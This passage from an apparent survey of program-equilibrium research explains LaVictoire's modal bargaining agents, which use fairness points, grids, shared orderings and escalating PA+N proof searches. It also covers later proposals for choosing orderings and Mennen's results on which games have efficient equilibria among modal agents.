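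In a game with only one Nash equilibrium, the natural choice for Z is the player's action in that equilibrium. Two programs that make conditional offers then play a much simpler game, in which each only has to choose a point in the feasible set to offer. If they offer the same point, they get those payoffs, and if they don't, they get the equilibrium payoffs. LaVictoire sets the equilibrium payoffs to (0, 0) and keeps the outcomes that both players prefer to the equilibrium, which in the bargaining game means the whole feasible set.

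A program that offers only (3, 2) gets nothing from one that offers only (2, 3). Offering several deals along the frontier avoids this but lets the opponent choose among them. Suppose player 1's program tries p = 1, then p = 1/2, then p = 0. Player 2 can read this in the code and submit a program that always outputs p = 0. Player 1's first two searches fail, the third succeeds, and player 2 gets its favourite deal.

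Splitting the difference also gives players a reason to hold out for more. If both programs average the two players' fairness points and player 1's is (2.5, 2.5), player 2 gets 2.5 by agreeing and 2.75 by claiming that (2, 3) is fair.

### The corner

LaVictoire therefore used the version of Yudkowsky's rule without a slope, in which an agent accepts every feasible point that gives the opponent no more than the agent's own fairness point would. If player 1 considers (a₁, a₂) fair and player 2 considers (b₁, b₂) fair, any point they both accept gives player 1 at most b₁ and player 2 at most a₂. The corner of their acceptable sets, (b₁, a₂), is the outcome of Armstrong's formula.

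The corner is feasible if each player's idea of fairness favours that player. On a graph with u₁ on the horizontal axis and u₂ on the vertical axis, the corner is then directly below player 2's fairness point and directly to the left of player 1's. It therefore lies inside the triangle formed by the two fairness points and (0, 0), and the players can reach any point in that triangle with a lottery.

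Suppose instead that both players are generous, and player 1 considers (2, 3) fair while player 2 considers (3, 2) fair. The corner is then (3, 3), which is not feasible. Both players accept every deal on the frontier, so they need another way to choose one.

### A grid of candidates

A modal agent can consider only finitely many options, so LaVictoire laid a grid over the feasible set. The grid has a line at each payoff a player gets from a frontier outcome without a lottery. The candidates are the feasible points where the lines cross, plus no deal. In the bargaining game, the lines are at 2 and 3 for each player. They cross at (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and all but (3, 3) are feasible.

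The corner takes one coordinate from each fairness point, so it is on the grid if both fairness points are. If they aren't, a coarse grid can waste value even when the players agree on what is fair. Two players who both consider (2.5, 2.5) fair would get only (2, 2) on this grid, because each would reject the deal that favours the other. Adding a line at 2.5 for each player solves this by creating three more candidates: (2.5, 2.5), (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5).

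A slope would also need a finer grid. If player 1 considers (3, 2) fair and uses a slope of 0.1, it allows player 2 at most 1.9 when player 1 gets 2, so it would reject (2, 2). On the original grid, the only remaining outcome would be no deal.

### Keeping the proof searches in step

Each agent could now go down a list of candidates, looking for a proof that the other will choose the same one. But it reaches the later candidates only if its earlier searches fail. Suppose that player 1's program tries (3, 2) and then (2, 2), player 2's tries (2, 3) and then (2, 2), and both search in PA. They fail to agree on (2, 2), even though both lists include it. To prove that player 2's program will choose (2, 2), PA would have to prove that the program's search for (2, 3) fails, and PA cannot prove that any search in PA fails. Player 1's program therefore finds no proof. Player 2's finds none for the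 same reason, and both players get 0.

FairBots don't have this problem, because a FairBot makes only one search and its partner never needs to prove that an earlier one failed.

The solution is to use a stronger theory for each new search. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes the same method in a different agent, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes an action once it can prove that the action leads to that outcome. In the "escalating" version, the agent moves to a stronger theory after every failed search. Later searches can then prove that earlier ones failed, because they can use the consistency of the earlier theories. However, escalation doesn't always make an agent predictable. The same post constructs a case in which a theory stronger than any the agent uses still can't predict its action.

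Two bargaining agents must also move to stronger proof systems at compatible rates. Suppose that player 1's program searches for (3, 2) in PA+1 and (2, 2) in PA+2, while player 2's searches for (2, 3) in PA+5 and (2, 2) in PA+6. PA+2 cannot prove that a search in PA+5 fails, so player 1's program doesn't find a proof about (2, 2) and refuses. Player 2's program therefore finds no agreement either, and both players get 0 again.

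### The shared ordering

Fallenstein suggested that the agents use a common ordering of the candidates, so that a point's place in the ordering tells both of them which theory to use. To find the best acceptable point, the ordering must respect what LaVictoire called the level of a point: the number of grid lines one meets on the way there from (0, 0), counting both directions. With the extra lines at 2.5, the levels in the bargaining game are:

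| Level | Points |
|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 2), (2.5, 2.5), (2, 3) |
| 3 | (2.5, 2), (2, 2.5) |
| 2 | (2, 2) |
| 0 | no deal |

The ordering goes from the highest level to the lowest. Within a level, any order works as long as both agents use the same one. LaVictoire assumed the shared ordering, and where it might come from became a separate question. Levels depend only on the number of lines, not on the distances between them, so they don't change if we rescale a player's utilities.

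Each program then does the following:

1. Go through the points in the shared order, skipping any that are unacceptable.
2. At the Nth point, search in PA+N for a proof that the opponent will play its part in that point. If there is one, play the matching part and stop.
3. If every search fails, play the equilibrium action.

The number N is the point's place in the shared list, counting any points the program skips. To see why, suppose player 1 considers (3, 2) fair, player 2 considers (2.5, 2.5) fair, and the list follows the table from left to right. The best point acceptable to both is (2.5, 2), which is fourth. Before reaching it, player 1's program searches only for (3, 2), while player 2's searches for (2.5, 2.5) and (2, 3). If each program counted only its own searches, player 1's would look for (2.5, 2) in PA+2. But player 2's program would have to fail a search in PA+2 before reaching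 that point, and PA+2 can't prove that this search fails. The programs would fail to agree on (2.5, 2) and again on (2, 2), and both would refuse. With the shared numbering, both look for (2.5, 2) in PA+4.

These programs are modal agents, although they have more than two actions. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* defines such an agent by one formula for each action and requires that provability logic prove exactly one of the formulas true. For example, on the original grid with the order (2, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2), a player 1 that considers (3, 2) fair has these conditions:

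- Choose (3, 2) if PA+2 proves that player 2 will choose it.
- Choose (2, 2) if the first condition fails and PA+3 proves that player 2 will choose (2, 2).
- Refuse if both conditions fail.
- Never choose (2, 3).

### Why the agents agree

If the corner is on the grid and feasible, it is the first point in the list that both players accept. Any other candidate that both accept gives at least one of them less than the corner does, and gives neither of them more. Reaching that candidate from (0, 0) therefore means meeting fewer grid lines, so it has a lower level and comes later in the list.

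If the ordering ignored levels, the agents could stop too early. In the example with (3, 2) and (2.5, 2.5), both players accept (2, 2) and (2.5, 2). If (2, 2) came first, they would settle there, and player 1 would get half a unit less with no gain for player 2.

The remaining step is to prove that the programs settle on the first point they both accept. Let k be that point's place in the list, A the statement that player 1 plays its part in point k, and B the same statement about player 2.

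1. Take any earlier point, at place j, that player 1 accepts. Player 2 must reject it, so player 2's program never plays its part in that point. PA can prove this from the code.
2. If PA+j proved that player 2 does play its part in point j, PA+j would contradict itself. PA+(j+1) has the consistency of PA+j as an axiom, so it proves that player 1's search at point j fails.
3. Since j is less than k, PA+k includes PA+(j+1). It therefore proves that all of player 1's earlier searches fail, and so that A is true if PA+k proves B.
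4. By the same argument with the players swapped, PA+k proves that B is true if PA+k proves A.
5. Löb's theorem holds for PA+k as well as for PA. The argument that makes two FairBots cooperate therefore shows that PA+k proves both A and B.
6. PA+k is sound, so both statements are true and the players get the payoffs at point k.

The second step explains why the theory must become stronger at every point. Consistency is enough there because PA can disprove the statement whose proof the search failed to find.

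The first step assumes that a player that rejects point j never plays its part in j for some other reason, so different points must call for different actions. This holds if each program names the whole deal. It can fail if each program names only its own payoff, and both players get what they name if the pair is feasible and 0 otherwise. Player 2 then names 2 both for (3, 2), which it rejects, and for (2, 2), which it accepts. PA then can't prove that player 2 won't name 2, so it becomes impossible to prove that player 1's search for (3, 2) fails. When we work through this version with the order (2, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2), the programs reach no deal. *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* includes an untested idea for telling points apart by the stage at which a payoff becomes provable.

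### The bargaining game

Now suppose player 1 considers (3, 2) fair and player 2 considers (2, 3) fair, with the original grid and the order (2, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2). At the first point, player 1's program skips (2, 3), and player 2's searches in PA+1 for a proof that player 1 will choose it, but no such proof exists. At the second point the roles are reversed, and player 1's search in PA+2 fails. At the third point both programs search in PA+3, which can prove that both earlier searches failed, and each finds a proof that the other will choose (2, 2).

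The chain of worlds used earlier for FairBot and PrudentBot confirms this. The axiom that PA+N adds holds from world N on. At any given world, a search in PA+N therefore succeeds if the statement it is looking for is true at every lower-numbered world from N up. At worlds 0 to N there are no such worlds to check, so the search succeeds automatically. The programs' choices are:

| | Worlds 0 and 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
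|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's program | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Player 2's program | (2, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The earlier pair of programs searched only in PA and tried the two frontier deals in opposite orders, and they ended up refusing. Here the programs still disagree at worlds 0 to 2, but the search for (2, 2) doesn't depend on what happens there, and they agree from world 3 on.

With the extra grid lines at 2.5, two agents that both regard an even coin flip as fair get (2.5, 2.5), so players that disagree about fairness each get a fifth less than they could have.

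A finer grid allows more opinions about fairness but needs stronger theories. With a line at every hundredth from 2 to 3, the grid has 5,151 candidates besides no deal, and (2, 2) is the last of them. Players with the most extreme views would have to search up to PA+5151 to reach the same agreement.

### What an opponent can gain

These agents also limit what any other program can get from them. If player 1 submits a modal bargaining agent with the fairness point (3, 2), no program that player 2 could submit gets more than 2. When the agent plays its part in some point, it has a proof that player 2 will do the same, so the outcome is that point, and player 2 gets at most 2. When it finds no proof, it plays its equilibrium action, and player 2 gets at most the equilibrium payoff of 0, because no reply to an equilibrium action does better.

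Against this agent, a modal bargaining agent with the fairness point (2, 3) gets exactly 2, so player 2 cannot gain by switching to another agent. Player 1 cannot gain by switching either, so the pair is a program equilibrium, even though both players would prefer (2.5, 2.5). Every pair of fairness points gives a program equilibrium if the corner is feasible and on the grid.

### More than two players

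With more players, each agent accepts an outcome only if no other player gets more than that player would get at the agent's fairness point. At the corner, each player gets the smallest amount that any of the others considers fair for it. Each program searches for a proof that all the other players will play their parts. If one of them rejects an earlier point, that search fails, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

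Suppose three players can choose among deals worth (3, 2, 2), (2, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 3), and each considers its own favourite fair. They get (2, 2, 2), which they can reach by choosing each deal with probability 2/7 and making no deal with probability 1/7. Choosing among the three deals with equal probability would give each player about 2.33.

One player's moderation no longer helps anyone in this example. If player 1 decides that 2.33 each is fair, players 2 and 3 still get 2 each, because each allows the other no more than that. In a larger group, one uncompromising agent is enough to limit the payoffs of all the others.

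LaVictoire wrote that the corner is also feasible in games with more than two players, but this isn't always true when the players can use only lotteries. Suppose that the deals are worth (4, 1, 3), (1, 4, 3) and (2, 2, 4), and that each player again considers its favourite fair. The corner is (1, 1, 3). But in every deal player 3 gets no more than players 1 and 2 combined, so no lottery can give (1, 1, 3). The best outcome that all three accept is (1, 1, 2), a coin flip between the third deal and no deal. The grid has no line at 2 for player 3, so the agents would miss this outcome and get nothing. They would need a finer grid, or some way for players to throw away part of their payoffs.

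*Cooperative Oracles* takes a more general approach that doesn't rely on a corner. Each player has a rule that specifies which of its own actions would leave it unexploited, given any combination of all players' actions. The player's fair set contains the combinations in which its own action is one of these. The rule must always allow at least one action, possibly a randomised one. The allowed actions must form a convex set, and the rule must satisfy a continuity condition. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one combination is in every player's fair set. Among such combinations, one can maximise player 1's utility, then player 2's among those that remain, and so on. No other mutually fair outcome is better than the resulting one for any player without being worse for another.

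This argument proves that a suitable outcome exists, but there may be more than one. In one of the post's examples, a player who objects to being exploited meets a second player who considers any outcome fair as long as that second player cooperates. Every outcome in which the second player cooperates is mutually fair, and none is better for both players than another, so the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

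Both approaches look for outcomes that every player accepts. Barasz and colleagues had also asked how three agents would divide a prize if any two of them could decide the split. Two players can then leave out the third, so a rule that requires everyone's consent doesn't determine how the prize is divided.

### What the construction assumes

LaVictoire assumed that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. If it had several, the programs might fall back on different ones, and there would be no obvious point from which to measure gains. The bargaining game doesn't meet this condition. If one player offers a deal, the other's best reply is to offer the same one, so every deal is an equilibrium. The construction still works because both programs fall back on refusing, and no program gets more than 0 from a player that refuses.

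The players also need shared randomness. To reach (2, 2), they could draw one number from 1 to 5, take the first deal on 1 or 2, the second on 3 or 4, and no deal on 5. If they drew separately, they would often choose different deals. They also need the same rule for interpreting the draw, since a player who read 1 as the second deal would break the agreement.

Finally, the proof assumes that the programs can search without limit and that every theory they use is sound. Unlimited search matters less if each program already has the other's formulas and the information that it is a modal agent, because the program can then compute the outcome from the chain of worlds in finitely many steps. A program that receives unfamiliar code has to find the proofs itself.

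## How the agents could agree on an order of offers, 2015

LaVictoire left two problems open when he presented these agents. First, the agents need the same ordering of the candidate deals, but the game doesn't provide one. Second, when both agents are generous, they both accept several of the best deals, so the ordering determines who gets more, and each agent would do better under a different one.

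Mismatched orderings can reduce a player's payoff even if neither player is generous. Suppose player 1 considers (3, 2) fair and player 2 considers (2.5, 2.5) fair, so the best deal they both accept is (2.5, 2). On the grid with extra lines at 2.5, this deal has the same level as its mirror image, (2, 2.5). If player 1's list has (2.5, 2) fourth and (2, 2.5) fifth, and player 2's list has them the other way round, the programs look for (2.5, 2) in different theories and fail to agree on it. They settle on (2, 2), which is sixth on both lists, and player 1 loses half a unit. Neither player had a reason to prefer one list to the other, so if they could have exchanged a message beforehand, either could have proposed a list and the other would have agreed.

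### Generous agents

Suppose player 1 considers (2, 3) fair and player 2 considers (3, 2) fair. Both accept every deal on the frontier, so they settle on whichever comes first in the shared ordering. Player 1 gets 3 if (3, 2) comes first and only 2 if (2, 3) does, so a message no longer helps much.

If each programmer writes the ordering that suits their own player, player 1's program looks for (3, 2) in PA+1 and (2, 3) in PA+2, while player 2's program looks for them in the reverse order. On the original grid, the programs never look for the same frontier deal at the same stage, so they agree only at (2, 2), which is third on both lists. The players would get the same payoffs if each program looked first for the deal that favoured the other player.

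The researcher Jessica Taylor suggested that an agent should accept only deals that give neither player more than the agent's own fairness point does. That leaves one best deal, in which each player gets the smaller of its payoffs at the two fairness points. Nothing changes for agents whose ideas of fairness favour themselves, and generous agents can no longer gain from the ordering. But generous agents also lose everything they could have shared. In the bargaining game they again get (2, 2). If two agents are dividing a dollar and each offers all of it to the other, the only outcome they both accept gives them nothing, so they would have to destroy the dollar, as another participant noted.

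That participant proposed treating each agreement as the start of another round. After agreeing on (2, 2), the agents would negotiate over the outcomes that both like at least as much, and the rounds would continue until the agreement stopped changing. Someone replied that this again rewards hard bargaining when the agents are biased in their own favour, as in the earlier example where the agent who asked for 90% of each remainder did better than the one who asked for 80%. The objection is weaker for generous agents, who already gain by becoming a little less generous. But nobody saw an obvious way to express a second round in provability logic.

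A reader of *Cooperative Oracles* later made a similar suggestion for cases where several outcomes are fair to everyone. The agents would apply their ideas of fairness again to the outcomes that remain, and repeat this until the set stops shrinking. This does not help if the outcomes each agent accepts are fixed, because two generous players who accept the whole frontier in the first round will accept it again in the second. It could help only if what the agents consider fair changed as the set got smaller.

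### Drawing orderings from a bag

One participant proposed a preliminary stage for agents that can't communicate but don't care which ordering they use. Each program has a bag of orderings that its programmer thinks the other programmer might also consider natural. It draws one and looks in PA+1 for a proof that the other program will adopt it. If it finds none, it puts the ordering back, draws again and looks in PA+2, and so on. Once the programs have agreed on an ordering in PA+n, they look for its first deal in PA+(n+1), its second in PA+(n+2), and so on, skipping deals they don't accept.

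If the bags overlap, the chance that the programs have not yet drawn the same ordering at the same stage falls exponentially with the number of stages, though it can fall slowly. If each bag holds ten orderings and only one is in both, the chance of a match at each stage is 1 in 100. The chance that the programs still have no agreed ordering is 37% after 100 stages and about 0.7% after 500.

Someone asked why the agents couldn't pick an ordering at random, since the construction already gives them shared randomness for lotteries. The reply was that they would still have to agree on which ordering each random outcome stands for, which is much like the problem they started with.

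The bags don't help generous agents. Player 1 has a reason to fill its bag with orderings that start with (3, 2), and player 2 with orderings that start with (2, 3), so the bags may have nothing in common.

### A list of products

Another proposal doesn't use a grid. Each program names only the payoff its own player should get. If the two payoffs form a feasible pair, the players get them. Otherwise, both get 0. The programs share a descending list of products u₁u₂ that ends in 0, instead of an ordering of deals.

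For each product on the list, an agent finds the point on the edge of its own acceptable set where the payoffs multiply to that number. For example, the list might be 6, 4, 0. If player 1 considers (3, 2) fair, the edge of its acceptable set is the line u₂ = 2, and player 1's points are (3, 2), (2, 2) and, by convention, (0, 0). If player 2 considers (2, 3) fair, player 2's points are (2, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 0).

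The agents then go through two phases. In the speculative phase, an agent tries to get more than it considers its due. With m products on the list, it multiplies the payoff at its first feasible point by m, then by m/2, m/3 and so on down to m/m, which is 1. At step k it looks in PA+k for a proof that the other player will name a number that is acceptable and that forms a feasible pair with its own. In the bargaining phase, it works down its list of points in the same way, using PA+(m+i) for the ith product. For player 1 in this example, the searches are:

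| Theory | Phase | Player 1 would name | What player 2 must name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA+1 | speculative | 9 | nothing fits | fails |
| PA+2 | speculative | 4.5 | nothing fits | fails |
| PA+3 | speculative | 3 | 2 | fails |
| PA+4 | bargaining | 3 | 2 | fails |
| PA+5 | bargaining | 2 | from 4/3 to 2 | succeeds |

Player 2 runs the same searches with the players swapped. In PA+3 and PA+4, each program needs the other to name 2 while it names 3 itself, so neither finds a proof. In PA+5, each will name 2 if it can prove that the other names a suitable number, and 2 is suitable. By Löb's theorem, both proofs exist, so the players get (2, 2).

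The speculative phase matters when both players are generous. Suppose the list has five products starting from 6, player 1 considers (2, 3) fair and player 2 considers (3, 2) fair. Each thinks it is due 2, so each tries 10, 5, about 3.33 and then 2.5. The first three attempts fail because nobody can get more than 3 in this game. In PA+4 each can prove that the other will name 2.5, and they get (2.5, 2.5). With only three products, they would try 3, 1.5 and 1 times their claims and get (2, 2). In general, a long list lets generous agents get their modest claims multiplied by the same number, which is roughly the largest the game allows.

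This doesn't keep the agents from losing the dollar, because each treats zero as its due, and any multiple of zero is zero. If each agent instead keeps ten cents for itself and offers ninety to the other, a suitable list lets both raise their shares to about fifty cents.

A generous player still gets less than it could. Suppose player 2 considers (3, 2) fair. If player 1 raises its own claim from 2 to 2.5, the common multiple falls from 1.25 to about 1.11, but player 1's payoff rises from 2.5 to about 2.78. If it claims 3, it gets 3. Player 1 has an incentive to claim more until it asks for everything player 2 is willing to give.

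Rescaling the utilities makes no difference if the list is fine enough. Multiplying player 2's utilities by 1.2 also multiplies every product by 1.2, so points with equal products still have equal products. A payoff that is 1.25 times a player's due is still 1.25 times the player's due in the new units.

If the list is evenly spaced, the programs need to agree only on the first product and the number of steps. The largest feasible product, 6.25 in this game, would be a natural place to start because Nash's solution selects it. A coarse list wastes value. With the products 6, 3 and 0, the two players who insist on their own favourite deals would settle on (1.5, 1.5), because each would go straight from naming 3 to naming 1.5.

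The scheme also allows for Yudkowsky's slopes, which would have required a finer grid. With slopes of 0.1 and products starting from 6 and spaced half a unit apart, the same two players would each get about 1.86, close to the 1.89 at the exact corner.

### Long random sequences

In a later idea, the agents don't need a shared list. Each agent's code contains a long sequence of deals drawn at random from those it accepts. The probability of drawing a deal worth u to the agent is proportional to e^(Ku), for some positive number K, so deals with a higher payoff for the agent are more likely to be drawn. At stage i, the program searches for a proof in PA+i that if it plays its part in the ith deal on its own list, the other player will play the matching part. If it finds one, it plays its part. If every search fails, it plays the equilibrium action.

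The programs can agree at stage i if both sequences have the same deal there. The draws are independent, so we multiply the two probabilities. For a deal worth (u₁, u₂) that both players accept, the result is proportional to

e^(K₁u₁) × e^(K₂u₂) = e^(K₁u₁ + K₂u₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the two agents' weights. For a deal that either player rejects, it is zero. A match is therefore most likely at the mutually acceptable deal where K₁u₁ + K₂u₂ is largest. If the corner of the acceptable sets is feasible, it gives each player the most that the other will allow, so it maximises this sum whatever the weights are.

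To see how well this works, suppose that player 1 considers (3, 2) fair, player 2 considers (2, 3) fair, and each draws from three deals: its own favourite, (2, 2) and (1, 1). If both use the same K, the results are:

| K | Chance that the first match is (2, 2) | Average number of stages to a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 15 |
| 2 | 98% | 71 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 446 |

A larger K makes a wasteful agreement less likely, but most of the draws are then deals that one agent or the other rejects. The agents therefore need much longer sequences, which require much stronger theories.

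For generous agents, the weights affect which deal they reach, as the ordering did. If both accept the whole frontier and use the same K, every frontier deal is equally likely to be the first match, because u₁ + u₂ is 5 for all of them. If player 1 uses a larger K than player 2, deals near (3, 2) become more likely. Each player therefore gains by using a larger K than the other, but this risks running out of draws before they match.

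### When one action fits two deals

This argument assumes that the programs reach an agreement whenever they draw the same deal at the same stage. As with the grid, they may fail to agree if each program names only its own payoff. *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* showed that the search requires different stages to lead to different outcomes, a condition called injectivity.

Suppose player 1's sequence is (3, 2), (2, 2) and player 2's is (2, 2), (2, 2). Both have (2, 2) at the second stage. But player 2 names 2 in pursuit of (2, 2), and 2 is also the number that player 1 needs for (3, 2). The chain of worlds gives:

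| | Worlds 0 to 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names | 3 | 3 | 2 | no deal |
| Player 2 names | 2 | no deal | no deal | no deal |

At world 2, player 1's search for (3, 2) still succeeds. PA+2 therefore can't prove that player 1 will move on to (2, 2), so player 2's second search fails and both players get nothing. If each program named the whole deal, they would agree on (2, 2).

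An untested way to tell deals apart by timing is to give the agent a sequence of actions and payoffs. At stage n, the agent takes the nth action if it can prove that some proof in PA+n, but none in PA+(n−1), guarantees the nth payoff. Two agreements in which the agent names the same number would then count as different because they become provable at different stages. The statement the agent tries to prove wouldn't have to mention its action.

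The idea can't work as written because the agent looks for the proof in PA, which can't prove that any statement is unprovable in PA. The agent would at least have to search in a stronger theory at each stage.

### What the agents may take for granted

The discussion of products also led to a simpler method. The agents would tell each other their acceptable sets in advance, and each would calculate which feasible outcome acceptable to everyone has the largest product. Each agent would then play its part in that outcome if PA proved that the result would be fair by the agent's own standard, and name 0 otherwise. This works for any number of players with convex acceptable sets, whereas the two-phase version needs extra conditions on those sets when there are more than two players. The simpler method also gives two generous players (2.5, 2.5) and splits the dollar evenly.

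One participant rejected it because it needed too much prior coordination. Another asked why that was a problem, given that the agents already shared a protocol, a list of products and a source of randomness. The reply was that whatever the agents rely on should be available in their environment, whoever they are, and they should deduce the rest. A natural ordering or a natural list of products might qualify, and generating shared random bits could count as an ordinary action. But the exact shape of another agent's acceptable set could contain an infinite amount of information, which no environment would supply.

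The standard for robust cooperation came from FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues called robust because it doesn't require the programs to have the same code. It is hard for bargaining agents to meet this standard and also know each other's acceptable sets. They receive each other's code, which contains the sets, but an agent would have to recognise which part of an unfamiliar program describes what that program considers fair. FairBot only has to prove a theorem about what the program does.

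Whether an ordering can be natural in the required sense depends on what the agents have at stake. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* describes Thomas Schelling's account of games in which every way of coordinating gives the same payoffs, so that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". Experiments have repeatedly found that people coordinate well in such games. Agents whose ideas of fairness favour themselves face a game of this kind when they choose an ordering, since any shared ordering that respects levels gives them the same payoffs. Generous agents face a different kind of game, because each ordering favours someone. Schelling thought incidental details could settle bargaining problems too, but in those problems each agent has a reason to find different details striking.

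Even without a conflict of interest, symmetry can't supply a complete ordering. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two cases in which players with different ideas of what stands out still have a unique focal point. In one, symmetry groups the options so that only one is in a group by itself. In the other, several options are each in a group by themselves, but the players agree on which of these stands out most. On the frontier of the bargaining game, (2.5, 2.5) is the only deal that stays the same when the players swap places, so symmetry can single it out. But (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5) are mirror images, and the ordering has to put one of them first. The agents need a convention, such as putting the deal that is better for player 1 first, and they must also agree on who is player 1.

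The list of products avoids this, because mirror-image deals have the same product. It needs only a starting value and a number of steps, so it is the most plausible of these proposals for two programmers to arrive at separately. The random sequences seem to need even less, but two agents that draw from a continuous range of deals would almost never draw the same one. The person who proposed them suggested that each agent instead look for a proof that it will get at least the payoff it wants, so that the agents need not consider the same deals.

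However natural their lists are, all of these methods still require the programs to move to stronger theories at compatible rates.

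## Which games have stable and efficient agreements, 2016–2018

LaVictoire's agents need a Nash equilibrium to fall back on, and he assumed that the game had exactly one. In 2016 the researcher Alex Mennen asked whether arbitrary games always have an equilibrium when every player submits a modal agent, and whether that equilibrium can be efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for some players and worse for none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both answers are yes, since FairBot against PrudentBot is a strong equilibrium, but Mennen showed that this is not true of every game.

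### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The ordinary game has one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability and each wins half the time. But if the players submit modal agents, the game has no equilibrium. Even if one player draws its agent at random, the other can win with probability as close to 1 as it likes.

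The proof uses the chain of worlds, in which a modal agent's choice can change only finitely many times before it settles. Suppose player 2's agent always makes the choice that would have beaten its opponent at the previous world. Once the opponent settles, player 2's agent wins at every later world. For example, suppose player 1's agent chooses heads if PA proves that player 2 will choose heads, and tails otherwise. If player 2's agent starts with heads, the choices are:

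| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's agent | heads | heads | tails | tails |
| Player 2's agent | heads | tails | tails | heads |

The final choices differ, so player 2 wins.

A modal agent can react to its opponent up to some world N and then stick with its answer to what the opponent did there. It needs this cutoff because an agent that reacted forever might never settle on a choice, and so would not be a modal agent. In the example, N = 2 is enough. There are only countably many modal agents, so if player 1 draws its agent at random, some finite set contains that agent with probability, say, 99.9%. Player 2 can pick an N large enough that every agent in the set has settled by then, and so beat them all.

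Player 1 can do the same to player 2 with a still larger N. The game is like a contest to name the larger number, which has no equilibrium either. In an equilibrium, each player would have to win with probability 1.

The problem is that the agents are deterministic. A player can pick its agent at random, but it does so before the programs read each other, so by then no uncertainty remains about what the agent will choose.

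### Three pirates

Another of Mennen's games has no strong equilibrium, for a different reason. Three pirates have ten gold coins, and each proposes a way to divide them. If two of the proposals are the same, the pirates divide the coins that way. If all three differ, the coins go overboard.

When all three pirates make the same proposal, none of them can change the result alone, because the other two proposals still match. Any division can therefore result from an ordinary equilibrium, even one pirate getting all ten coins. But for every division, some pair of pirates can do better by switching together. For example, if each pirate expects a third of the treasure, any two can switch to a proposal that gives them five coins each. The core is empty, as in the $300 nomination game, because any pair can secure the whole prize.

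Neither using modal agents nor letting the agents randomise helps. Mennen felt that the example was somehow unfair, because shifting alliances are a harder problem than coordinating on something better for everyone. It therefore seemed reasonable to ask only for an efficient Nash equilibrium, which in two-player games is the same as a strong equilibrium.

### Coordinating on who is exploited

Mennen's next game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploitation produces more in total than cooperation. Both players get 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and get 2 each, but this is no longer efficient. If each player instead flipped a coin between CooperateBot and DefectBot, each would average 3.25. More generally, if both cooperate with probability p, each averages

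2p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 7p²,

which is largest at p = 4/7 and comes to 23/7, or about 3.29.

The players would do better still, averaging 5 each, if exactly one of them defected every time and each was equally likely to be the defector. Modal agents can make their own shared coin to decide who defects. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so a modal agent makes the same choice there against every opponent. That choice has no direct effect on the payoffs, so it can serve as a signal.

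Player 1 has two agents to choose from. X₁ cooperates at world 0 and X₂ defects there, and both end up doing the opposite of whatever player 2's agent does. Player 2 also has two. Y₁ ends up cooperating if its opponent cooperates at world 0, and Y₂ if its opponent defects there. The payoffs are:

| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| X₂ | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

If each player picks one of its two agents with equal probability, each averages 5. As with Fortnow's combined random strings, neither player can shift the odds by favouring one of these agents as long as the other player picks fairly.

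Mennen generalised the trick to any game and any lottery over its outcomes. Player 1 privately draws an outcome and submits an agent that plays player 1's part in it. The agent's choices at the lowest worlds encode the other players' parts in binary, which the other agents decode and play. In the bargaining game with deals worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), player 1 could flip a coin and signal the result. Both players would then average 2.5 without the shared randomness that LaVictoire's agents needed. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, and here player 1 has a reason to bias the coin toward (3, 2).

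The four agents in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma aren't in equilibrium either. Player 2 can submit DefectBot, which exploits both X₁ and X₂ and gets 10 every time. Mennen therefore replaced each agent with an infinite series of versions, numbered from 0. Version n of X₁ cooperates only with opponents that every lower-numbered version of X₂ exploits. The same rule applies with X₁ and X₂ swapped, and Y₁ and Y₂ are related in the same way. Each player picks one of its two series with equal probability, then picks version n with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ.

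DefectBot now exploits only version 0 of X₁ and X₂, which player 1 submits 10% of the time. The other versions defect, so player 2 averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A subtler program could exploit higher versions of one agent, but only by letting the lower versions of its partner exploit it. For example, if player 1 submits a program that exploits Y₂ up to version n, it averages at most 5 − 3.1 × 0.9ⁿ. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the players have an equilibrium in which each gets 5.

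Mennen proved that a player can average more than 2 in equilibrium only by submitting, with some probability, modal agents of arbitrarily high rank, where rank is the number of layers of simpler agents a definition refers to. Suppose player 1 averaged more than 2 and there were a highest-ranked agent X among those it might submit. X would have to exploit some agent Y that player 2 might submit. Player 2 could then replace Y with an agent that tests its opponent against a few others, defects if it recognises X, and otherwise almost always gets the same results as Y. Player 2 would do better, getting 1 instead of 0 against X, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. Real programmers can't satisfy this condition because they can only write programs up to some size.

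### Agents that randomise

Mennen then allowed the agents themselves to randomise. Each agent has a finite list of lotteries over its actions and chooses one based on what it can prove about the other agents' probabilities. All the probabilities must be algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients). PA can prove or disprove any polynomial inequality between such numbers, so the chain of worlds still determines the outcome of every match.

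With these agents, every game with algebraic payoffs has an equilibrium. By Nash's theorem, any game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. If the payoffs are algebraic, it has one with algebraic probabilities, because the real algebraic numbers satisfy the same first-order statements about addition, multiplication and order as the real numbers. Each player can submit an agent that plays its equilibrium lottery regardless of what it can prove about the others. Because these agents don't react to each other, a player who submits a different program gains no more than it could by changing its action in the original game. In matching pennies, each agent flips a coin.

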